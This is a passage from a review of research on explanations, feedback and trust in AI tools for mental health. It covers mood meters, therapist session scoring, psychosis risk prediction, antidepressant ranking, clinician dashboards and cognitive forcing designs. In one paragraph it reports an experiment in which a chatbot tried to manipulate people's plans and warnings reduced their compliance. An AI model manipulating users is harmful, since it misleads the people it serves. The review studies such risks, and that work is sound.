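Chance could explain much of that result. A meter that moves at random will be on the right side for about half its users, and those people had little reason to call it inaccurate. Among 12 people, a majority of nearly two to one is close to an even split. The researchers also had no working meter for comparison, and they revised the page after each of the first four participants. They accept that the sample is far too small to show how common such trust is.

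Participants' written comments about the meter are stronger evidence. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the meter rise both times and concluded that it had recognised family and trust as good things. Another added a few positive words to the end of a gloomy paragraph, saw little response and called the meter's lack of sensitivity "somewhat impressive". Both took the meter's behaviour as a sign of intelligence, even though it responded to positive words in one case and barely responded in the other.

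Such tests are too short to reveal that a meter is random. If a random meter has an even chance of rising after each word, it will rise after two positive words in a row a quarter of the time. Typing the same paragraph twice would have been a better test, since a real meter should give the same reading both times.

Some participants made excuses for the meter when it didn't match their mood. "I did not give it enough to work with," one wrote. The researchers thought three participants' comments suggested they believed the meter could detect their real feelings behind their words. One of the three, after a strongly negative reading, commented that the week had been hard but that the writing alone should have scored closer to neutral. That comment may show such a belief, but it could also be a polite complaint that the meter was wrong.

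Springer and colleagues link these reactions to earlier research by Warshaw and colleagues on KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users hesitated to correct the program's descriptions of them even when they disagreed.

The random meter gave no reasons for its readings, but a false sentence about what it did and a gauge that moved as people typed were enough for them to come up with their own. The researchers infer that users may demand much less of an explanation than designers had thought. They recommend short explanations, with more detail for those who want it. In the long run, they want independent auditors to check such software, much as inspectors check shop scales.

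### Showing which words moved the meter

The next version of the E-meter, described in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), did analyse the text. Its model learned from 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their mood. It gives each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights of the words a person uses. On entries it had not learned from, the model accounted for a quarter of the variation in mood, and its estimates were off by an average of about 16 points out of 100.

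Some users saw only the gauge, while others also saw each word the model recognised highlighted in green if it was positive and in orange or red if it was negative. Because the model only adds up words, the highlighting shows nearly the whole calculation. It is therefore a faithful explanation, unlike the invented reasons in the antidepressant experiment.

Springer and Whittaker first had 12 students think aloud while using the meter. Six saw the highlighting as they typed, and the other six saw it only after they finished. Only half of those who began with the gauge alone figured out roughly how the meter worked. One suspected that it was responding to tone of voice or was fake.

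The highlighting had opposite effects on two of these students. One had called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy, but after seeing the highlighting explained its mistake sympathetically. The meter went word by word, the student said, so it had counted "my best friend" as positive in a sentence about the friend's arrest. The other had assumed that the meter compared the number of positive and negative words. The highlighting didn't fit that idea, and the student's comment about a solid theory falling apart became the paper's title.

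A larger experiment tested whether this difference depended on how well the meter's reading matched the user's own. The 41 participants, recruited online, each wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the gauge alone or with highlighting. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how positive their writing was, how positive the meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the meter was. The researchers measured "expectation violation" as the gap between the first two ratings. If a user considers her writing strongly negative (1) and thinks the meter rated it slightly negative (3), the gap is 2.

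A second paper, *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), appears to report on the same 41 people, since the payment, average time taken and results all match. The two papers therefore count as one experiment. Both report that participants had passed a mental health screening, so the results come from people in stable mental health, not patients.

The researchers fitted this equation, in which highlighting is 1 for people who saw it and 0 for everyone else:

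perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap − 1.41 × highlighting + 1.06 × gap × highlighting

It predicts these ratings:

| Gap between the user's rating and the meter's | Gauge alone | Gauge with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.99 | 5.59 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 4.91 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 4.23 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 3.55 |

The two lines cross where the meter's rating and the person's own rating differ by about 1.33 points (1.41 ÷ 1.06). Highlighting made the meter seem less accurate to people whose own rating it had matched or nearly matched, and more accurate to people whose rating it had missed by 2 points or more.

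These figures illustrate the pattern but don't measure it reliably, because the published standard errors are inconsistent with the p-values. The gap coefficient's standard error of 0.601 would give a p-value of about 0.006, but the printed value is below 0.0001. The highlighting coefficient's standard error of 0.198 would give a p-value far smaller than the printed 0.007. The table may have the two standard errors swapped, but switching them back would still give a p-value of about 0.025 for highlighting, not 0.007. The equation also predicts impossible ratings for large gaps, such as 0.05 on a scale that starts at 1 for a gap of 4 with the gauge alone.

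Simple correlations show the same pattern. Among people who saw only the gauge, the correlation between the gap and perceived accuracy was −0.90, so they rated the meter as less accurate when its error was larger. Among those who saw the highlighting, the correlation was −0.18, which could be due to chance. By this measure, a faithful explanation made trust less calibrated, because people's ratings followed the meter's errors less closely.

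But a single reading is poor evidence of a meter's accuracy. People whose mood the meter matched rated it close to 7 out of 7, although its model accounts for only a quarter of the variation in mood and would often misread them on other days. Those who saw the highlighting had better evidence. One noticed that the meter scored "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled". Another complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." Someone who sees errors like these, even when the total is correct, has good reason to expect the meter to be wrong later, so a rating of 5.6 may be a better judgement for them than 7.

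The experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right, because participants rated the meter only once and may have been judging either that one reading or the meter in general. Researchers could instead ask people how likely the meter is to read their next entry correctly, then check whether it does. If highlighting made those predictions more accurate, people would have learned something useful about the meter, even if they rated it lower.

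Springer and Whittaker attribute the pattern to how people use explanations in conversation. People who are surprised want a reason, and getting one reassures them. When everything seems to be going well, an unrequested explanation mainly draws attention to small faults. They suggest that software could detect when a reading has surprised the user and explain the reading only then.

That would suit a developer who wants people to keep using the product, but it could easily mislead users. Those who had just received a bad reading would see reasons that restored their trust, while those who trusted the meter after a lucky match would not see its mistakes. The researchers partly accept this, writing that users' false beliefs about a system need to be corrected and that designers must draw attention to errors when the consequences would be severe.

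Seventeen of the 41 participants said they had changed their writing to influence the meter. Doing so made no detectable difference to how accurate they thought the meter was. In a mood diary, however, people who write to influence a meter may no longer be recording how they feel, and a clinician who later reads the diary would not know.

### When a reading changes the feeling

The E-meter experiments use the user's own rating as the correct answer, but seeing the system's reading can change that rating. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues (2018) showed 64 people the signal from a sensor that measures small electrical changes in the skin. They presented the signal in one of three ways: as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation. The interpretation significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions.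 Some overrode their own judgement because they thought the system had privileged access to their feelings.

Both labels are believable because the skin responds to excitement as well as to stress. The sensor can detect that a person has reacted to something, but not whether the reaction was pleasant. The emotion came from the label, and people accepted it even though they described ways of testing the system. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively.

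This makes it harder to measure how accurate a mood tool is. Suppose a woman would rate her mood as 3 out of 7 on her own. The tool gives 5, so she reconsiders and settles on 4. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1, and by the E-meter equation her rating of the tool's accuracy would rise from 3.52 to 5.26. The tool looks more accurate only because it changed the answer researchers are checking it against. In the E-meter experiment, people rated their writing after watching the gauge, so this may have happened there too. To avoid it, researchers would have to record people's mood before showing them a reading.

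Feedback may sometimes be meant to change how people feel. Springer and Whittaker point to research by Costa and colleagues on a wearable device that regulated anxiety by giving people false feedback about their heart rate. An anxious person might be grateful for such a device, but a tool that calms people by misreporting their state can't also alert them or their doctor when they are getting worse.

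None of these experiments shows how patients would respond. Someone with depression might defer to a mood reading more than a healthy volunteer would, because she is learning in treatment to question her own gloomy conclusions. Or she might defer less, if professionals have misjudged her before. A false reading that her mood was improving might lead her to put off asking for help, and a false reading that it was falling could discourage her.

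Explanations would not necessarily protect a user from accepting a wrong reading of her mood. Danish psychiatric patients strongly wanted explanations, but people in the E-meter experiment who received a bad reading thought more highly of the meter when they could see how it had reached the result. Chatbots can give more persuasive reasons than the E-meter's coloured words, and fluent written explanations led lay people in the skin disease experiment to accept more wrong answers. If a chatbot tells a user she sounds hopeless and quotes one of her sentences, she can check only that she wrote it. If she was already unsure how she felt, the quotation may lead her to accept the chatbot's reading too quickly.

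### Session scores that therapists can question

Therapists are less able to judge whether a score for their session is correct than users are to judge a reading of their own mood. A therapist knows what she meant by a remark, but not how the client heard it. People learning a skill also often misjudge how well they are doing, so a score that surprises a therapist may still be correct.

*Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* lists six aspects of a session that CORE-MI, the tool for motivational interviewing, reports on: empathy, the general spirit of the method, the ratio of reflections to questions, the percentage of questions that are open, the percentage of reflections that are complex and the percentage of the therapist's behaviour that adheres to the method. According to Atkins (2017), in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference*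 of an implementation research society, its developers used 1,825 sessions to build and test CORE-MI. People had coded 356 of these sessions in detail, which gave the software examples of specific skills to learn from.

The definitions behind the scores are quite precise. Flemotomos and colleagues, whose later system uses the same kind of feedback platform, give examples from the coding manual. If a client says "The court sent me here", the reply "That's why you're here" is a simple reflection. "This wasn't your choice to be here" is a complex reflection because it adds meaning the client did not state. Replying "Sure you can" to a client who doubts that she can do something is coded as confronting her.

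Many therapists would object that they were being encouraging. Suppose the software finds 16 remarks in a session that count towards adherence, and 4 of them, including two of this kind, go against the method. The therapist's adherence is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Because the platform lets her find the sentences behind the number, she can see that the two remarks lowered her score by 12.5 percentage points. She can also see that the software applied the manual correctly, so her disagreement is with the manual. If she had instead said "Sure, you can tell me", and the software had missed the last two words, the mistake would be the software's. She could not distinguish these situations if she saw only the 75% score.

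The overall ratings are harder to contest. An empathy rating describes the whole session, and no list of sentences can fully account for a score of 3 out of 5. A therapist who disagrees can reread the transcript and form her own opinion, but she can't find where the software went wrong.

Hirsch, Soma and colleagues (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, asked 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors to conduct a mock session, then interviewed them about CORE-MI's report on it. Novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they considered them objective. Experienced counsellors were more likely to question scores that didn't match their own view of how they had done. Some participants struggled to work out what the measures meant, although ten praised the layout as clean and simple.

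A novice who accepts a wrong score may give up a good habit, while experienced counsellors may keep a bad habit for years if they reject a correct score. The interviews can't show which mistake was more common. Researchers could find out by asking trained raters to score the same sessions, then checking whether counsellors objected mainly to the scores that the raters also thought were wrong. The difference between novices and experienced counsellors is also tentative, because the study had only 21 people with one mock session each, though it fits the finding that lay people accept explained advice more readily than doctors do.

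The report prompted eighteen of the participants to reflect on their use of the method's techniques, and seven discussed areas for improvement. All the participants thought CORE-MI could support feedback and supervision, particularly as a starting point for conversations between trainees and supervisors. In those conversations, a supervisor might challenge the software when a trainee is reluctant to.

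Four counsellors worried that employers could misuse the tool, and *It's Hard To Argue With A Computer* also discusses surveillance in its account of the interviews. If a manager uses the scores to decide who gets a contract, a therapist needs to see the sentences behind a score to appeal against it. She may also change what she says to improve her score, for example by adding reflections that raise the ratio but don't help the client, much as E-meter users changed their writing to move the gauge.

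The review *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* describes a usability study by Imel and colleagues in which more than 80% of 21 providers found CORE-MI easy to use and intended to adopt it. These were probably the same 21 people. Their answers show that they found the tool acceptable, but don't show whether its scores were right.

### Whether feedback improves therapists' skills

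Some of the same researchers later tested whether automated feedback changes people's behavior. In *Development and Evaluation of ClientBot*, Tanana and colleagues (2019) built a simulated client that people talk to by text. They randomly assigned non-therapists to receive either feedback during the conversation on their use of open questions and reflections, or no feedback. According to *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*, 151 people took part, and those who received feedback used these skills more than the comparison group while the feedback was active.

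The researchers had predicted that the gain would last after the coaching ended. That would be much better evidence of learning, because a person can follow an on-screen prompt without being able to manage alone. Earlier research found that live suggestions can distract learners and encourage over-reliance, and that performance sometimes gets worse once the help stops.

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, avoided this problem by testing people after the feedback had stopped. They recruited 94 novices in the United States and Britain, most of whom had studied psychology, social work or a related subject. Each had a ten-minute text conversation with a patient simulated by a language model, practised with a second for 20 minutes and then talked to a third for ten minutes. Half, chosen at random, received feedback during the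 practice.

The feedback came from another language model, trained on experts' comments. It labelled each of the trainee's replies as showing strengths or needing improvement. If a reply needed improvement, it explained what the trainee should aim for at that point in the conversation and what to change, and suggested an alternative wording.

Trainees who received feedback used reflections and questions better afterwards, with gains of 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations, while those who only practised did not improve. The largest difference between the groups was in empathy, at 0.72 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a trainee with feedback would have about a 70% chance of outscoring one without it. But most of this difference came from the practice-only group, whose empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations. The feedback group's gain of 0.23 was not statistically significant.

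Louie and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the decline. The simulated patients responded sceptically to suggestions, so trainees in both groups learned to make fewer inappropriate ones. But the patients responded the same way to empathetic and unempathetic replies, so trainees without feedback had no sign that empathy mattered and gradually neglected it. On this account, the feedback partly made up for a fault in the simulation. A human client who felt understood would probably open up more, and a trainee could learn from that without software feedback.

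The way the researchers measured skill may also have favoured the feedback group. Separate software scored the conversations, and the researchers trained it mainly on the same collection of expert comments that the feedback model had learned from. If those experts preferred certain phrases, the feedback would have taught trainees to use them and the scoring software would have given them higher scores for it. The scoring software also made errors. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when software misses examples of a skill or flags false ones, was between 0.56 and 0.77 for the four skills. Ratings by people who didn't know which group a trainee was in would be more convincing.

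In their written reflections, trainees who had received feedback wrote about the importance of listening and empathy, while those who had only practised remained focused on solutions. This suggests that the feedback changed trainees' aims as well as their phrasing, though they may have been repeating the feedback they had just received.

The experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Trainees received the labels, the reasons and the alternative wordings together, and the alternative wordings alone might have been enough to produce the effect. A group that received only the labels would have tested whether reasons help people learn.

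Explanations in training also serve a different purpose from those given with a diagnosis. A comment that a trainee offered advice too early is useful if she did, even if that isn't why the model gave her reply a low score. Whether the comment is sound therefore matters more than whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. However, a fluent but unsound comment could do lasting harm, because the trainee may apply it to every later client.

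SimPatient, another training program, shows trainees how each remark affects a simulated patient with an alcohol problem. It tracks the patient's sense of control, confidence in resisting cravings, insight, and temptation to drink (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025, *Scaffolding Empathy*). Professional and student counsellors found it highly usable and satisfying. Its charts explain unusually directly why a remark worked or failed, but the patient is simulated, and a real client might respond quite differently to the same remark.

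Lyssn, which several of CORE-MI's developers founded, reports that 96% of learners on a course in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis found its AI feedback accurate, and that all of them said their skills had increased. Users also rated the E-meter slightly accurate even though its readings were random, so Lyssn's figures can't show that the feedback was right or that anyone's skills improved.

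Comparisons with human raters are better evidence of accuracy. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, a study from 2026, 16 people scored ten sessions of motivational interviewing and 16 scored ten sessions of CBT. The language model's scores followed patterns broadly similar, but not identical, to those in the raters' averages. An average of 16 ratings smooths out much of the disagreement between individuals, so it is a good benchmark for the software as a whole. But a therapist who contests a score for one session usually has only a supervisor to ask, and two supervisors may disagree.

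Whether clients benefit is the most important question and the hardest to answer. In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) studied a ten-week programme for therapists who treat anxiety and depression, which combined automated feedback on sessions with repeated practice of each therapist's weaker skills. They assessed whether the programme was feasible and acceptable, and took a first look at its clinical usefulness. If clients improve under such a programme, the feedback, the practice or both could be responsible.

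*Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health*, the protocol for an American project, describes a test of whether AI feedback improves therapists' CBT skills and their clients' outcomes in publicly funded clinics. The project's registry entry, the University of Pennsylvania's *AI-Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT*, covers a preliminary field trial with ten therapists and two supervisors and lists the study as completed.

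Lyssn's *Can AI Expand Access to Psychosis Treatment?* describes a randomised trial in which clients improved significantly when their therapists received the company's AI-enhanced training in addition to the usual training. If the comparison group received only the usual training, the benefit could be due to the extra hours of practice rather than the feedback.

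## The form of the explanation and the clinician's control

Clinicians find explanations easier to follow when they describe symptoms instead of listing single words. They also rate a tool as more useful when they can decide how much each outcome counts. Studies from 2026 support both findings, but few tested whether these designs improve decisions.

### From words to symptoms

Fong and colleagues designed CHiRPE, the prototype that estimates psychosis risk, to give its reasons in terms that clinicians use. They built it from 943 transcripts of the PSYCHS, a standard interview for detecting people at high risk of psychosis. The 581 people interviewed were between 12 and 30 years old. The tool works in four steps:

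1. Software divides the transcript by symptom. The PSYCHS covers 15 kinds of symptom in a fixed order, including suspiciousness and ideas of guilt, so the software can match the interviewer's questions to the standard ones and cut the text where the subject changes.
2. A language model rewrites each segment as a short paragraph in the third person.
3. A second model labels each paragraph as high-risk or healthy, and the majority decides the label for the whole interview.
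4. SHAP gives each word in the paragraphs a share of the result. The software averages the shares by symptom for a bar chart and finds the sentence that counted most towards high risk. A third model can then write up to three sentences about the symptom and add a quotation from the interview.

CHiRPE was right about 91% of the time, compared with about 84% for a program that labelled every case "high risk", since about 84% of the cases were high-risk. The improvement was mainly in recognising healthy people. One version of the classifier recognised 40% of them from unprocessed transcripts and 81% after the first two processing steps, while the share of high-risk people it found fell only from 96% to 93%. Most of this gain came from dividing the text by symptom, which also made the results easier to read by making the symptom chart possible.

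Trained research assistants assigned the labels, which show who was at high risk, not who later developed psychosis. CHiRPE could therefore match every label and still fail to predict who develops psychosis.

Twenty-eight clinical experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants, rated how interpretable they found seven ways of presenting the reasons:

| Format | Average rating (1 to 5) |
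|---|---|
| Chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with influential words coloured | 2.50 |
| Chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Chart of symptoms with one narrative | 4.32 |

The preference for the text formats over single words is clear. The differences among the four highest-rated formats could be due to chance, which is a good reason to use the simplest of them, the selected sentences. These come directly from the text the classifier read, whereas the narratives are written by another model that had no part in the prediction. In an automated check, 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source. If a narrative contains three statements and the errors fall at random, about one narrative in five has at least one error. The narrative model is also instructed to include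 a quotation that supports its point, so a clinician would not see anything the patient said against it.

A narrative about one symptom also can't fully explain a result that depends on a majority of the paragraphs. Someone with one alarming symptom and 14 unremarkable paragraphs could get a "healthy" label. The symptom chart would at least show the clinician the alarming symptom.

The study measured the experts' preferences, but they didn't use CHiRPE to assess anyone, and nobody tested whether they could spot its mistakes. The questionnaire described the tool as "very exciting" and asked experts to consider whether they understood why it had made its decision, but people can believe they understand a decision when they don't. One expert couldn't tell whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. A better test would give clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect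 CHiRPE labels and compare how often they caught the incorrect ones with each explanation format.

### Who sets the weights

CHiRPE's users can only accept or reject its result, however readable its reasons are. Some treatment-selection tools let the doctor change part of the calculation. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 13 psychiatrists and 9 primary care doctors. Each doctor read three hypothetical cases of depression. For each case, the doctor chose one of five antidepressants, used a prototype and then chose again.

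The prototype estimated each drug's chance of bringing remission and its risks of weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. For one patient, the doctor saw only these probabilities. For another, the prototype ranked the drugs using weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on for that patient. For the remaining patient, the doctor set the weights with sliders, and the ranking changed as the sliders moved. Both rankings used a weighted average:

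score = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Each *v* is the drug's value on one outcome, and each *w* is the weight given to that outcome.

| | Adjustable weights | Fixed expert weights | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.41 | 3.27 |
| Changed their first choice | 33.3% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| Said they had changed it | 59.1% | 36.4% | 54.5% |

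Doctors found weights they could adjust with sliders significantly more useful than fixed weights or the probabilities alone. The fixed and adjustable versions had the same explanation, a stacked bar that divided each drug's score among the outcomes, so the sliders must account for the difference between them. One psychiatrist said that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". A primary care doctor preferred the fixed weights because "it felt like magic" and asked what the point of AI was if doctors had to set the weights themselves. The sliders did not take significantly more time. Doctors spent an average of about six minutes with the sliders and nearly seven with the probabilities alone.

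The changes in treatment are much weaker evidence. Only 56 of the 66 cases had a recorded first choice, and the percentages correspond to 6 of 18 doctors, 3 of 19 and 5 of 19. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Kleinerman and colleagues suggest that experts dismiss a tool that sets the weights for them, but the fixed ranking may have matched more of the doctors' first choices.

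Doctors also overstated how often they changed their minds. With adjustable weights, 13 of the 22 said they had changed their choice, but at most 10 could have done so, even counting all four whose first choice was not recorded. In the MedAssist survey, by contrast, doctors who had been against treatment understated the tool's influence.

A change also isn't necessarily an improvement. The researchers made up the probabilities, drawing on published evidence and expert opinion, and didn't score any choice as right. At least one author is affiliated with Aifred Health, a company that makes such tools, which is another reason to want an independent study.

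### The case of Emma

One of the hypothetical patients, Emma, shows how much the weights matter. She has moderate to severe depression and is very concerned about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. The article calls the values in the formula "normalized" without giving the method. A simple approach is to use the chance of remission as it stands and to value each side effect as one minus its risk. With equal weights, the results in percentages are:

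| Drug | Chance of remission | Risk of sexual dysfunction | Risk of weight gain | Score: remission and sexual dysfunction | Score: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 46 | 25 | 5 | 60.5 | 72.0 |
| Venlafaxine | 44 | 10 | 6.5 | 67.0 | 75.8 |
| Escitalopram | 42 | 17 | 3 | 62.5 | 74.0 |
| Mirtazapine | 41 | 3 | 50 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| Bupropion | 39 | 5 | 1.2 | 67.0 | 77.6 |

Sertraline ranks first if only remission counts. Adding sexual dysfunction puts mirtazapine first, because its scores of 41 and 97 average 69. Adding weight gain drops mirtazapine to last and puts bupropion first, although bupropion has the lowest chance of remission. Emma might reasonably accept a 7-point lower chance of remission to avoid the side effects she fears, but that is her decision, and a model can't predict it.

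Venlafaxine ranks above bupropion if remission counts for more than about twice as much as each of the two side effects. Sertraline returns to first place only when remission counts for nearly seven times as much. A doctor who moved the sliders with Emma beside her could show her where the ranking changes, and Emma would learn more about her options than she would from a single ranking.

The same flexibility lets a doctor justify any of the five drugs, because with Emma's figures some combination of weights puts each one first. Even escitalopram narrowly comes first if remission is weighted at 10, fatigue at 8, weight gain at 2 and sexual dysfunction at 0. One doctor in the study said that the tool "confirmed the decision I had in mind". A doctor who adjusts the sliders until her favourite drug comes first will get the same confirmation. The weights are at least visible, so a colleague could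 point out that the ones favouring escitalopram ignore sexual dysfunction, one of Emma's main worries.

The ranking also depends on how the values are scaled, which the sliders don't control. Another common method of normalizing gives the best drug 100 and the worst 0 on each outcome. Sertraline's 7-point advantage over bupropion in remission then counts as much as the 22-point gap between the highest and lowest risks of sexual dysfunction. With equal weights, venlafaxine comes first on this scale whether or not weight gain is included, so the doctor would have got a different drug with the same weights.

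A weighted average also can't represent a limit, such as a patient's refusal to take any drug with more than a 10% risk of weight gain. The doctor controls only how the predictions are combined, so adjusting the sliders won't reveal whether the model has overestimated Emma's chance of remission on sertraline.

### Summaries that link to the data

Other designs let the clinician check the tool's source data. MIND is a dashboard for reviewing a patient before an appointment. It summarises clinical notes, session transcripts, questionnaire scores and data from phones and wearable devices, but doesn't diagnose. Statistical rules find patterns such as an earlier bedtime, and a language model turns them into short statements about the patient. A button beside each statement opens the charts and highlighted passages it is based on.

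Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026) compared the MIND dashboard with a plainer one that put the same data in separate tabs. Sixteen mental health clinicians used each dashboard for six minutes on a simulated patient. They rated MIND higher for supporting decisions (5.68 out of 7, against 4.62) and for revealing hidden information (5.75 against 3.93), but rated the information about equally trustworthy (5.93 and 5.87). Because both dashboards showed the underlying data, the study tested the effect of arranging and summarizing the data, not the value of being able to check the summaries against it.

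In interviews, four of the 16 clinicians said the button made them more confident in the statements. One would generally trust the AI "as long as I can check the raw data myself". Another said "I trust AI fully", and Zou and colleagues thought two of the clinicians trusted it too much. Two experts had reviewed the dashboard's content before the study, so there were probably few errors to find, and the researchers didn't grade the clinicians' reviews. Clinicians could have given MIND the same ratings without checking any of its statements.

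TheraTrack is a similar tool for therapy homework, such as mood logs and records of upsetting thoughts. A language model summarises a client's entries and links its claims to them, and the therapist can ask a chat assistant where a claim came from. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) had 14 therapists try it with one simulated client for 15 to 20 minutes. Eight reported strong trust in the summaries, and the other six reported moderate trust. The study didn't test a version without links, so it can't show how much trust the links added.

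Some sceptical therapists compared the summaries with the charts and original entries before they trusted them. Others trusted the summaries from the start, and the links reassured them further. They found it hard to imagine that the tool could make something up when they could easily open the client's own data. But the links only help therapists catch errors if they follow them. Wang and colleagues warn that a linked summary can still leave out relevant context or give a plausible but wrong interpretation, and they think the therapists mostly trusted their own ability to check it. Some therapists worried that beginners would accept a neat summary too readily.

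*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study outside mental health, also measured accuracy. In it, 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians assessed cases with and without a tool whose reasoning they could inspect. The tool made them significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. The paper attributes the added confidence to clinicians checking the tool's reasoning. But senior clinicians checked more, and their average confidence rose by only 0.22 points out of 5, compared with 0.69 among juniors. If checking had produced the confidence, one would expect the seniors' confidence to rise more, though with nine seniors and seven juniors, the difference may mean little.

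To find out whether links protect people, researchers would have to plant errors in the summaries, record which links clinicians open and compare the results with those from a version without links.

### Asking clinicians to decide first

Some tools are designed to make the clinician check the AI's advice. They may hide the advice until she has entered her own answer, make her wait for it, or prompt her to say why it might be wrong. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to force people to think instead of accepting advice by habit.

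The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), compared three cognitive forcing designs with two ordinary ways of explaining AI advice among 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, especially among people who enjoy thinking hard. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they also made people less likely to follow correct advice. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

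Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is right. If a prompt makes clinicians follow wrong advice 15 percentage points less often and right advice 5 points less often, then by the break-even formula it helps when the tool is right less than 75% of the time and does harm above that. The psychiatrists in the antidepressant experiment already ignored most of the good advice, so a prompt that made them more sceptical could easily have left their patients worse off.

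Forcing has done worse in some recent tests, including the one closest to psychiatry. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that Vejandla and colleagues studied decisions about mental health emergencies made with biased AI advice, and forcing did not reduce the bias. In *AI Watchdog*'s own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. They followed its suggestions 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time with a well-timed warning. When the warning also required a written reply, it had no detectable benefit over no help. Each group had only 30 people and little was at stake, but a psychiatrist with a full clinic would probably have even less patience for the extra work.

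Deciding first can also make people hold on to a wrong answer. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but they were only 49.8% accurate after seeing its answer. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of initial confidence lowered their odds of switching by about 42%. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without making them more accurate.

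Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar tendency in psychologists, who trusted AI triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. A psychologist who has just typed in her judgement will notice at once whether the tool's advice matches it. If she evaluates the tool only by that match, deciding first will protect her from some of its errors but not from any that she makes too.

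Giving people only part of an explanation is a gentler way to make them think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people could check the explanation against the problem itself, which a psychiatrist choosing an antidepressant mostly can't do.

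### Showing how sure the tool is

Showing the uncertainty of each prediction could help clinicians judge which ones to doubt. Emma's predicted chances of remission range only from 39% to 46% across the drugs. If each had a margin of 10 points either way, a doctor would see that the predictions gave almost no reason to prefer one drug and could concentrate on the side effects. Kleinerman and colleagues' prototype showed no margins. MIND doesn't measure uncertainty, and Zou and colleagues suggest adding it.

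Some evidence favours showing users how confident an AI is. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical AI improved diagnostic accuracy more when it displayed its confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people used confidence scores as intended, accepting high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones.

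But the form of the explanation matters. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. A vague phrase such as "this may suggest depression" lowers reliance on good and bad results alike. A confidence score that varies from patient to patient can at least help distinguish between them, though people may not pay much attention to it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*'s own experiment on answering questions with AI help, the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

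Explaining the AI's uncertainty seems to add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 both with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and with no explanation. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, but the type of explanation made no difference.

Uncertainty scores also don't help clinicians catch errors to which the tool assigns low uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a test in which five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model that displayed its uncertainty. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of these predictions were correctly marked as uncertain, but others had low uncertainty scores, which misled the experts. The test was very small and had no comparison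 group without scores. The danger is greater in psychiatry, where a model trained on clinicians' ratings will show the least uncertainty when it repeats mistakes those clinicians make consistently.

Telling people plainly that a tool makes mistakes may help them resist its biases. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting. In the first, participants learned how often the AI was wrong, presented either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Warnings that emphasised the risk of error reduced the influence of the AI's biases on people's decisions. Developers of a depression tool that is right about 80% of patients could instead tell users that it is wrong about one in five. Like any figure for overall accuracy, though, the warning would be the same for every patient.

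## Evidence from working clinics

Trials with real patients suggest that one depression tool may help people recover, and that pop-up alerts make clinicians much more likely to ask about suicide. They don't show whether explanations contributed, because none of the trials described here compared the same tool with and without its explanations.
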